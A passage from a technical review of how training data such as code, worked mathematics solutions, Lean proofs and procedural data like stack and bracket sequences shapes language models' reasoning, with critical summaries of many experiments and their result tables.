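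Experts also do not necessarily specialize by subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 features that best predict when a model will use a given expert and grouped them by meaning. In two open models, each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, whereas an expert devoted to one subject should have one. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts in the deep layers of one of these models mostly perform narrow functional or syntactic tasks. A change in how a model routes mathematics questions could therefore reflect notation more than inference.

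Experts are also hard to compare across separately trained models because their numbering is arbitrary. Expert 7 in one model may correspond to expert 12 in another. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) presents an algorithm for matching them. Zhao and colleagues describe no such matching, and they don't report how much two runs on the same data diverge, which would show how much divergence is normal. A stronger test would be to disable the affected experts and check whether performance on hard mathematics drops.

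### Changing the form of code

Another way to find out which features of code matter is to alter the code and test how training on it affects a model. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, with 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini write 120,000 solutions to programming tasks, spread evenly over ten languages. They then altered all the solutions in one way at a time and fine-tuned a separate model on each version.

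One program puts a full stop before every consonant in a text. These are some of its altered forms.

| Version | Sample | Result compared with the original code |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | `FOR EACH character IF not vowel` | Often as good or better, except at writing code |
| Flowchart | `[Read char] → {Vowel?}` | Often as good or better, except at writing code |
| Nonsense keywords | `garply i not in baz` | Often close, as part of a group of hard-to-read versions |
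| Misleading comments | `# WARNING: Code may summon aliens` | Often close, as part of the same group |
| Plain-language steps | Append '.' before consonants | Generally the worst |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that changing code's structure does more harm than changing its meaning, especially on mathematics and programming tests. But their structural changes include rewriting code as pseudocode or flowcharts, which often matched or beat the original code. The harm must therefore come mostly from the other structural changes: removing whitespace, using an invented language, and rewriting code as plain-language steps. A compact outline of the algorithm seems to work well as training data, even if it cannot run or its comments are false.

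They also compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on code, on ordinary instructions, and on an equal mixture of the two. The version trained on code or the one trained on the mixture did best on 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and on 64% of natural-language tasks. Chance alone would give 50%, since two of the four versions were fine-tuned on code, so the evidence for a benefit to natural-language tasks is modest.

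These experiments test fine-tuning, not pretraining. The models had already seen large amounts of text and code, and may have coped with pseudocode because they already knew real code. A model pretrained on pseudocode and no real code might learn less. The results show which forms of code data can draw on or refine existing abilities, but they are weaker evidence about which forms create those abilities.

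### Programs, visible steps and explanations

One explanation for code's benefit is that it contains executable logic. A program has to be exact, so learning to predict it might teach exact inference. The best support comes from Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), who trained models from scratch on one of ten programming languages or one of three collections of ordinary text in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...*. Nearly all the models trained on code did better at logical inference than those trained on text, and how deeply the programs were nested also affected the results. However, the models trained on code also followed instructions better, which may account for some of the gain.

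Executable logic is a poor explanation for the mathematics results. Zhao and colleagues found that pure code did not improve performance on hard mathematics overall, and Waheed and colleagues found that code was still useful when it could not run. Executable logic does seem to help models follow programs. On CruxEval, pure code raised the 32-expert model's score from 10.6 to 24.8 and the larger dense model's from 28.1 to 35.9. Practice at tracking changing variables could produce such gains.

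A second explanation is that code helps because it sets out procedures step by step. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how much individual pretraining documents influenced a model's answers. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematics problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and code was strongly over-represented among the influential documents. These findings and the scaffold experiment both fit this explanation.

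The plain-language steps that gave poor results described how to write a program, as in "define a function" or "check if the input is valid", and did not follow a calculation through, so they don't necessarily count against this explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used text that does. A language model wrote step-by-step accounts of programs running, including the values of their variables, and the researchers checked the results against the real ones. After further training on 2.6 million such accounts, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on nine mathematics tests rose from 57.4 to 64.8. Qwen 2.5 7B's average rose only 1.2 points, and its score on MATH fell from 50.9 to 44.8. The main comparison is with models that had no extra training, and nearly half the accounts came from mathematics problems, so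 it can't show that narrated programs are better than the same amount of raw code.

The remaining candidate is the explanatory text around code. *MegaMath* (2025) compares several additions to mathematical web text in short training runs of a model with 1 billion parameters. It gives each addition two scores, the first for written reasoning and the second for writing programs that a computer then runs.

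| Training data | Written reasoning | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| Text with raw code | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Text with interleaved explanation and code | 22.5 | 28.1 |

Raw code improved scores only when the model could answer with a program, while the interleaved data improved them with or without one. But a language model generated the interleaved data from mathematics documents, and an automatic check removed code that failed. The interleaved data's advantage may come from the extra mathematics or the cleaner writing.

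*MathCoder2* (2024) separates the parts more carefully. A language model extracted calculations from mathematical text, stated the conditions and result of each, and wrote matching Python code. The researchers then added different parts of this material to the training data of a small code model.

| Added material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text rewritten, without code | 15.7 | 21.3 |
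| Code only | 14.6 | 22.1 |
| Reasoning steps only | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Reasoning steps with code | 17.8 | 25.5 |

Steps alone did slightly better than code alone, and combining the two did best. The rewritten-text control makes it less likely that polished writing alone explains the results, though the combination also contains more material than either part.

For mathematics, the evidence favours documents with visible steps, ideally next to the code or symbols they explain. The most useful documents contain both steps and explanation, so it is hard to separate their effects. These tests mostly let models write out their work, which models can learn to do by imitating documents with visible steps, so the gains may be limited to written reasoning.

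### Why studies of code disagree

Some of the disagreement about code comes from differences in what researchers removed. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup as code and took GitHub and Stack Exchange out of their text-only data, so their comparison measured something close to the combined effect of pure code and code-text data. Zhao and colleagues left code-text data in both models and measured the effect of pure code alone. If pure code lowered a score by one point, code-text data raised it by three, and the effects added up, the first team would correctly report a gain of about two points and the second a loss of one.

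| Study | What counted as code | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Programs, markup, notebooks and forum pages | Higher scores on short questions before cooldown |
| Petty and colleagues | Source files with comments | Better arithmetic, worse results on several language tasks |
| *MegaMath* | Programs selected for relevance to mathematics | Almost no change in written mathematics at moderate shares |
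| *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* | Programs without comments | Lower average scores in mathematics |

The definition is unlikely to explain everything, since the studies also used different tests and trained on code at different stages. None of them has measured q directly. Zhao and colleagues attribute earlier gains to code-text data, but they never trained a model without it. Four pretraining runs could settle the point, one with both kinds of data, two with one kind each, and one with neither. Each run would replace any omitted data with web text and keep the amount of mathematics fixed.

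## Mathematics and written reasoning in pretraining

Worked math solutions show their steps, much like the cognitive scaffolds of Zhao and colleagues. Many developers now add these solutions to pretraining data, often using ones that another language model wrote. How much this helps depends on what data they replace and on later training.

### A worked solution and a bare fact

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of training data directly in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. One of their documents states that Nevaeh Tristan Kay's assessor is Jesse Alexis McCann. Another states that McCann's trainer is Delaney Emma Chadwick. In a worked example, the question is whom you reach from Kay by following "assessor" and then "trainer", and the solution gives both facts in order and then the answer, Chadwick.

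Each single-fact document teaches the model one lookup, while the worked example teaches it to start the second lookup from the result of the first. Training also corrects the model at every step of the worked example, whereas an example with only a final answer would not show where the reasoning went wrong. But the worked example is longer than the two facts together and contains no new ones, so with a fixed number of training tokens, adding more worked solutions leaves less room for facts they don't mention.

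Training on worked solutions may do little to improve a model's internal computation. When the model predicts the second step, the first is already in the text, so it never has to do both steps internally.

### How to divide a fixed budget

To study the trade-off, Huang and colleagues built a small artificial world with 64 entities and 8 relations. Each relation is a random permutation of the entities, so there are 512 facts of the form "relation r takes entity e to entity e′". A problem gives a starting entity and a list of L relations, which the model has to apply in order.

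The researchers withheld a fraction q of the facts from the reasoning traces, though the model still saw those facts individually. They then tested the model on chains that included at least one withheld fact. To succeed, it had to use a fact in a chain after seeing that fact only on its own.

Both kinds of training example begin with the same prompt. A single-fact example trains the model only on the first entity it should reach, and a trace trains it on all L entities. A weight β sets the balance:

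loss = β × (loss on the first entity) + (1 − β) × (average loss over the L entities of a trace)

A one-layer transformer did better on the withheld facts when trained on a mixture of single facts and traces than on either alone. The best share of single facts generally rose with chain length. It generally fell as the researchers withheld more facts from the traces, though some curves were too flat to identify a clear best share.

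Huang and colleagues also derived the best weight for a simplified linear model with many entities. With z = L(1 − q), it is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

| Chain length | Facts withheld from traces | Best weight on single facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.50 |

The weight always stays between one third and two thirds. The formula gives more weight to single facts when chains are longer only because the loss averages over the trace, so each step of a longer trace counts for less. This is a reasonable way to represent a fixed budget, but the result reflects how much of that budget long traces use and does not mean that long chains teach less.

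The people and their relations come from a follow-up experiment in ordinary English, which used 1,024 facts and a six-layer model with 12 million parameters. Mixtures again did best, and the best mixture for four-step problems had more single facts than the best mixture for two- or three-step problems.

All these models write out every intermediate result. A one-layer network can barely chain lookups between tokens internally, so its success on four-step problems shows that it learned to reason in writing.

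### Worked solutions in ordinary mathematical text

Huang and colleagues then trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of real mathematics. They mixed FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with worked solutions from the MathLake dataset. They measured the loss on the reference solutions to the GSM8K problems.

| Share of worked solutions | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|
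| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 30% | 1.674 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 60% | 1.817 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The lowest loss was at 20%, but 10% was almost as good. The best share probably depends on how many distinct solutions are available. MathLake's solutions totalled only 277 million tokens, so the model trained on them about 7 times at 20% and 36 times at 100%, where it largely memorised them. A larger collection might have supported a higher share. The experiment also isn't a clean test of the theory, because mathematical web pages contain many worked solutions as well as facts.

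In another set of runs, the researchers kept worked solutions at 20% of the total training data but varied when they were introduced. The loss was 1.744 when they were present from the start, 1.771 when they were introduced after 4,000 of the 10,000 steps, and 2.411 after 8,000. Delay brought no benefit, though delays of up to 4,000 steps made little difference. Part of the harm from the longest delay must come from keeping the total constant, which left only worked solutions in the last 2,000 steps.

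Some developers wait to add specialised reasoning data. The recipe for *ZGCM-1*, for example, adds it only after the first 0.99 trillion tokens. Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune their models or apply reinforcement learning, so a small early advantage might not last through the rest of normal training. Their measure also covers only written reasoning. It scores how well a model predicts each step of a solution given correct earlier steps, which is easier than solving the problem.

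### Adding reasoning in pretraining or in fine-tuning

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, followed larger models through the later stages of training. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only a general corpus, which already contained mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers replaced 20% of that corpus. One of these three received a large, diverse collection of 336 billion tokens, another received a small set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long chains of thought, and the third received both.

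They then fine-tuned all four on the small set. The tests before and after fine-tuning differed, so the averages below can be compared only within a column.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

In the paper's comparison table, the baseline scores 26.6 after fine-tuning. That figure appears to be an average over several fine-tuning sets, while the other rows use only the small set, on which the baseline scored 29.9.

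Adding the small set to the large one made almost no difference at first, but it raised scores by about four points after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7, compared with 37.9 for the baseline. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%, respectively. Fine-tuning may have harmed the baseline, which would explain part of the final gap. The baseline's average on two broad knowledge tests fell from 47.1 after pretraining to 38.9 at the end, while the other model's rose from 54.5 to 64.9. However, the test conditions also changed between these measurements.

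Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. To test this, they doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data, which raised its score to 34.0, still below the weakest of the other models. But if the extra examples came from the same small set, doubling closed more than half of the gap to that model, and they did not try larger amounts. The comparison also did not hold the total amount of reasoning data constant, since the other models had seen about 200 billion more tokens of it. The experiment clearly shows that a lot of reasoning data in pretraining helps. It is weaker evidence that the same data would help less if it came later, and it did not test adding the data in mid-training.

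Repetition also complicates their advice to favour diversity in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning. The model pretrained on the small set must have seen the same examples many times, because each would have needed about 167,000 tokens to fill 200 billion tokens without repeats. This may explain some of the model's poor results. The quality of the fine-tuning data did matter. The models pretrained on reasoning averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large one.

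Most of the gains were on mathematics, science and code problems that the models solved in writing. The study did not test whether the models could carry out longer chains of reasoning without writing them out.

### Machine-checkable proofs

Developers train specialised provers on Lean proofs, which are the strictest kind of worked solution. Leanstral 1.5, for example, was mid-trained on 6.5 billion tokens of Lean, according to *AIProver* (2026).

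Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Prover*, report a controlled comparison. They gave some models mid-training on 33.7 billion tokens about proving theorems, then fine-tuned these and the original models on the same 36,000 or so records of an agent writing proofs with Lean's help. The mid-training data goes well beyond finished proofs:

- **Decomposition:** a language model takes a verified proof and writes a plan, the smaller results that the proof needs and a complete proof assembled from them.
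- **Search:** software replays a proof, tries several possible next commands at each point and records which ones Lean accepts.
- **Revision:** a failed proof comes with a diagnosis of the error and a corrected version.
- **Agent records:** a model edits a proof, reads Lean's response and tries again.

Mid-training raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success rate by an average of 13.7 percentage points across three Lean benchmarks. Two newer models gained much less, with average increases of 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.1 for Qwen3.5-35B. They were tested on a different group of five benchmarks and had eight attempts at each problem. The newer models' earlier training may already have covered much of the material, or the extra attempts may have hidden some of the improvement.

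It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the formal proofs. About 17% of the corpus was proofs and critiques in ordinary mathematical language. The comparison models had no mid-training, so other mathematical data might have produced some of the same gain.

All these benchmarks require proofs in Lean, so they cannot show whether the improvement extends to informal reasoning. Success in either domain is poor evidence of success in the other. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics, warns that better scores on informal problems do not by themselves show that a model can write formal proofs.

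Even transfer within formal mathematics can fail. *OptProver* (2026) describes an attempt to extend a prover trained on olympiad problems to optimisation theory. Further training on carefully selected formal proofs could make the model worse at proving theorems. The paper attributes this to differences in proof style between sources, since learning a new style can displace habits that had worked well. If this can happen between two collections of formal proofs, the claim that such proofs improve general reasoning in English needs separate evidence. A direct test would mid-train one model on Lean proofs and another on the same proofs in ordinary language, then compare them on informal problems.

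### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it depends on what the model can already do. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models with 3 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved substantially, and its solutions gradually grew longer. Meta's Llama 3.2 improved little and tended to answer at once, then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

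The researchers suspected a difference in pretraining. They could not inspect Qwen's pretraining data, so they gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different mixtures and then repeated the reinforcement learning. One collection of mathematical web pages brought large gains, while another brought very small gains and did not stop the repetition. Adding short worked solutions to the better collection brought no further gain. Adding long ones, which may include self-checks and changes of approach, helped considerably but also made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in performance.

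Some of the benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning. Models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores at first, but the model with 100 billion did better after reinforcement learning. The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens and then gave three copies another 20 billion with short solutions, long solutions or both. At 3 billion parameters, the copy trained on long solutions averaged 23.5% on four main tests, while the other two averaged 25.5% and 27.3%. After reinforcement learning, it was the best of the three and matched Qwen2.5. An ablation that stops at pretraining can therefore rank two data mixtures in the wrong order.

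About an eighth of the 200-billion-token stage was code or text mixed with code, but the researchers did not test its effect separately. Some of the later solutions also came from material similar to the test problems, which probably improved the results. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models also did much better at written reasoning after reinforcement learning when their mid-training text had added reasoning than when it was raw text.

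### Creating skills or amplifying them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often compare pass@1, the success rate on one attempt, with pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@128 of 72%. Training that raises its success rate to 30% makes it far more useful, but the model could already produce the correct solution. Some studies find that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@128, which suggests that it amplifies abilities the model already has. Others find gains on problems that the original model could almost never solve.

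Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the two groups tested problems of different difficulty. They trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted an answer only if every written step was correct.

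On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems it improved both, if training used problems just beyond the familiar range, with 11 to 14 operations. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. If the training problems are too hard, every attempt fails, so there is no success to reinforce.

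Another experiment varied the setting of the problems. During pretraining, the model saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning could extend the longer reasoning to the second setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when that setting made up 1% of the data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. A small amount of simple data was enough because the model had learned to solve long problems in the first setting.

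With the same amount of compute, mid-training combined with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving mid-training a large share of the compute for problems just beyond the familiar range, and giving reinforcement learning a larger share for much harder ones.

Chess is easier to study closely because software can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and finished with reinforcement learning on puzzles.

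On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. The gains on correct moves could still be amplification, since a model already plays a move with a probability of 4% occasionally. The pass@128 results are similarly ambiguous, since a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts would give a pass@128 of only 1.3%.

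The results indicate that reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has into longer sequences than the model could manage before, but they provide no evidence that it can teach basic skills the model lacks.

It may also do less for long-horizon planning than for other parts of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the chess models included more alternative moves in their written analysis and chose better moves, but they did not analyze further ahead. They still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

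More pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective. The chess models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics. But they varied the amount of training and not the data mixture, so the results do not show which kinds of data prepare a model best.

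### Answers without a written trace

The chess study includes one of the few comparisons between models that write out their reasoning and models that don't. Before reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned some models to write possible continuations and others to give only the solution moves. Models of every size improved on pass@1 without written analysis. In the larger models, written analysis helped more on pass@16, especially for harder puzzles. Writing out continuations seems to help a model find a wider range of correct solutions.

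The models that gave only moves had to choose the first one without writing any analysis, so their improvement reflects some change inside the network. They could be looking further ahead or recognising familiar board patterns, and the scores do not show which. Longer pretraining also improved puzzle scores before reinforcement learning, even though the game records contained no written analysis.

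The researchers applied reinforcement learning only to the models that wrote out continuations. To test whether it can also lengthen internal computation, they could apply it to the other models and check their activations for future moves, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

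## Training on formal languages and simple algorithms before ordinary text

Code and worked mathematics contain facts, explanations and familiar wording as well as multi-step procedures, so it is hard to tell which of these helped a model. Procedural data is a cleaner test because it contains no facts. If training on it improves answers about films, cities or school science, either the model learned operations that carry over or the training left the weights at a size that makes later learning easier. Researchers can check for the second explanation by scrambling the weights.

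A stack is a memory that adds and removes items only at the top. A push adds an item, and a pop removes one.

| Operation | Contents afterwards, from the bottom up |
|---|---|
| Push A | A |
| Push B | A, B |
| Pop | A |
| Push C | A, C |

In a stack task, a training sequence lists operations, such as push A, push B, pop, push C, and then the final contents, A and C. The model trains only on predicting those contents, so it has to work out that the pop removed B without writing out the intermediate states. The next sequence uses different symbols, so memorising this one would not help. A model reading a program must similarly keep track of variables as their values change.

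Researchers usually train a model on data from formal languages and simple algorithms in a short stage before ordinary pretraining. They call this stage pre-pretraining or a warm-up. Anything the model learns in it has to persist through all the training that follows.

### Bracket languages and cellular automata

Much of this work began with training on sequences of brackets. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained models on nested brackets, known as a Dyck language. At each step, their generator either opens a new bracket, with probability 0.49, or closes the most recently opened one. A variant called Shuffle Dyck allows bracket pairs to overlap.

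In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that a warm-up on overlapping brackets helped models learn English. A model with 1 billion parameters that had this warm-up needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary run reached after 1.63 billion, about a third fewer. They also generated three imitations of the bracket data, which had the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but did not follow the rule for matching brackets. All three helped less than the real bracket data. They concluded that training on brackets helps a model learn the structure of grammar sooner.

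In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences that show a 12-by-12 grid changing over time. Each cell has one of ten states, and a rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Each sequence has its own randomly chosen rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the grids it has already seen.

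A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity on later text, code and mathematics by 4% to 6% in models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 30 is equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.) Warming up on the automata also worked better than warming up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. Reasoning scores rose less evenly. On GSM8K, pass@32 rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, while on a selection of BigBench tasks pass@4 rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

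*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), which used formal logical derivations as a warm-up, points out that earlier studies mostly measured loss and benchmark accuracy, often in short training runs. Those measures do not show which operations a model has learned.

### Testing one skill at a time

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) looked for particular skills by training tiny transformers, most with two layers, on one kind of procedural data (the warm-up) and then on one simple task. In the retrieval task, the input lists 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker, and the model must give that marker's value. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs for some of the warm-ups. In "reversed addition", numbers are written backwards so that carries move in the direction of writing. Rule 110 is a simple cellular automaton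 on a row of zeros and ones.

| Warm-up | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Overlapping brackets, 8 types | 9.6 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 84.1 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |
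| Best warm-up for the task, tokens shuffled | 10.3 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 69.9 |

The rise in retrieval from about 10% to 98% is far larger than the variation between runs, and it appeared with 4, 8 and 16 types of nested bracket. The other results are less consistent. Stack data made sorting and reversed addition much worse, and nested brackets helped or hurt sorting depending on the number of types. The paper's main result for each task is the best of 13 warm-ups, so chance may explain some of the smaller gains.

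The last row is a control that shuffles the tokens in each sequence, which keeps the symbols but destroys the rule that connects them. Shuffling removed the gains, so the models had learned something from the rule.

Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but not their arrangement. The best retrieval model's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 17.2%. Sorting accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 94.2%, still well above the 82.7% of models without a warm-up. Much of the benefit for sorting therefore seems to come from the sizes of the weights, so the gain is poor evidence that the warm-up taught the model an operation.

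To find where the useful structure lay, the researchers transferred only some of the trained weights to a new model, either those for attention or those for the MLP, the second step in each layer. After a warm-up on copying sequences, a model that kept all its weights scored 18.8% on retrieval, while one that kept only the attention weights scored 99.0%. What the MLPs learned in the warm-up had apparently interfered with retrieval. After a warm-up on four types of nested brackets, however, the model needed both parts. It scored 98.3% with all its weights, 11.6% with only the attention weights, and 8.7% with only the MLP weights.

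Parts from different models can also work together. A model that combined attention from one trained to remove duplicates with MLPs from one trained on Rule 110 scored at least 80% on all four tasks in the table. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same combination a year earlier.

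### How little procedural data is enough

Jiang and colleagues then moved to 12-layer models and ordinary pretraining data. Adding 2.1 million procedural tokens before the full set of ordinary data clearly lowered the later loss. This amount equals 0.3% of the web text, 0.2% of the code or 0.1% of the mathematics that followed. Larger amounts did not reliably lower the loss further. They then cut the ordinary data until the model with a procedural warm-up only just matched the one without.

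| Later training data | Tokens without a warm-up | Share needed after a warm-up | Procedural tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 55% | 2.1 million |
| Code | 1 billion | 67% | 2.1 million |
| Mathematics | 1.6 billion | 86% | 10.4 million |

For web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. Amounts this small would be easy to overlook when filtering a training set. But these runs were very short, and a good starting point matters most early in training. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, given 82 million procedural tokens and about ten times as much ordinary data, the shares of ordinary data needed to match the loss rose to 66% for web text and 75% for code. Even at the same loss, the model with a warm-up may know less, since it has seen fewer facts.

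Benchmark gains were modest. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on the science questions of ARC-Easy and from 27.6% to 28.3% on HellaSwag. A small code model with a warm-up solved a few of a set of basic programming problems, while the same model without one solved none in 80 attempts per problem.

Which layers were most useful to copy from the warmed-up model depended on the later training data. Copying only the attention layers worked best for code without comments, while copying the whole model worked best for commented code and math word problems. For web text, copying only the MLPs worked best and reduced the required share of text from 55% to 42%. This MLP result is odd because many researchers think MLPs store facts, and procedural data contains none. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that attention accounted for most of the benefit of training on their cellular automata, so which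 layers help most may depend on the warm-up data as well as the later text.

### Stack data and chains of facts

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of unwritten multi-step reasoning. They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters first on stack sequences, which made up about 1% of the total data, and then on educational web text, at 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 20,000 questions from one of three tests that require chaining facts from supplied passages.

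The models learned to give short answers with no written reasoning, so any chaining had to happen in the activations. The table shows the smaller model's F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| Test | Text only | Stack first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.1 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| HotpotQA | 41.3 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.4 | 51.2 | 0.9 |

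The two versions predicted web text about equally well. The larger model improved on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it was slightly worse at predicting text with the stack data. The loss therefore did not reflect the warm-up's benefits.

The gains appeared only on questions where each step depends on the previous result, such as where the director of a certain film was born. There was no consistent improvement on questions that compare or combine separate facts, such as which of two films came out first. A general improvement in reading would probably have helped with both kinds of question.

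An artificial task gave a clearer result. Each example lists, in random order, the ten links between ten symbols arranged in a circle, then names a symbol and a number of steps from one to four. The model must give the symbol reached after that many steps as a single token, so it can't write down any intermediate symbol. The researchers pretrained four-layer models on text, with or without a stack warm-up, and fine-tuned them on this task. The models with the warm-up learned faster for every number of steps and ended close to perfect, while those without it still failed on many four-step queries.

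In this experiment, a small amount of data with no factual content made it easier for a model to learn longer computations without writing out the steps. The models still needed fine-tuning to learn the task, so the results do not show that they could do four steps before fine-tuning. The text-only models might also have caught up with more training.

### Why a queue did not work

Shinnick and colleagues compared the stack with a queue, in which a pop removes the oldest item instead of the newest. The training data used the same operations for both. After push A, push B, pop and push C, a queue holds B and C. Models trained on the queue predicted web text about as well as the others, but did worse than models with no warm-up on the question-answering tests and the artificial task.

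The paper does not explain why such a small change matters so much. One possible reason is that a queue always ends up holding the most recently added items, whatever the order of operations. After nine pushes and four pops, for example, it holds the last five items pushed, so the model only needs to count and copy. This shortcut does not work for a stack, because which item a pop removes depends on the order of the pushes and pops before it.

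Another variant kept the stack but listed its final contents in random order. It did nearly as well as the original on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and a little worse on MuSiQue, but it led to slower learning on the artificial task. Most of the benefit therefore comes from working out what is left in the stack rather than from reporting it in order.

The researchers also replaced the stack-trained weights with random ones of similar size, or shuffled them. Models starting from either version learned the artificial task somewhat better than models with ordinary starting weights, but not nearly as well as those starting from the intact weights. Most of this gain therefore depends on how the weights are arranged, unlike in the sorting result of Jiang and colleagues.

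### When the stack data has to come

Shinnick and colleagues tried inserting the stack stage at the start of language pretraining, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and at the end. It helped most at the start, less in the middle, and not at all at the end. The early advantage persisted at every later checkpoint they tested, up to 2.7 billion tokens of text.

They suggest that early training on abstract data shapes everything the model learns afterwards. The scores for late training could also have a simpler explanation, which is that a model at the start of training can learn from stack data at a high rate because it has no knowledge of language to overwrite. A final stack stage at the learning rate of the original warm-up cut the MuSiQue score from 38.1, the score without stack data, to 23.6, presumably because it overwrote much of what the model knew about language.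 At a tenth of that rate the score was 37.9, perhaps because the model learned too little from the stack data to affect it.

More was not always better. Three further stack stages during pretraining raised scores on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but lowered them on MuSiQue.

According to the paper's summary, mixing abstract data with language is far less effective than training on the abstract data first. But the experiments that inserted this data later stopped language training while the model trained on the stack alone, so they did not test a true mixture. Developers normally mix code with text, and Aryabumi and colleagues found that code could still help in a final cooldown. The timing result may therefore apply only to data that contains no language.

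### Larger models and realistic mixtures

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the benefits of a warm-up persist with larger models and longer training. They first trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on about 1 billion warm-up tokens, mainly overlapping brackets, and then on one of four data mixtures. Most runs continued for 21 billion tokens, and the longest reached 100 billion.

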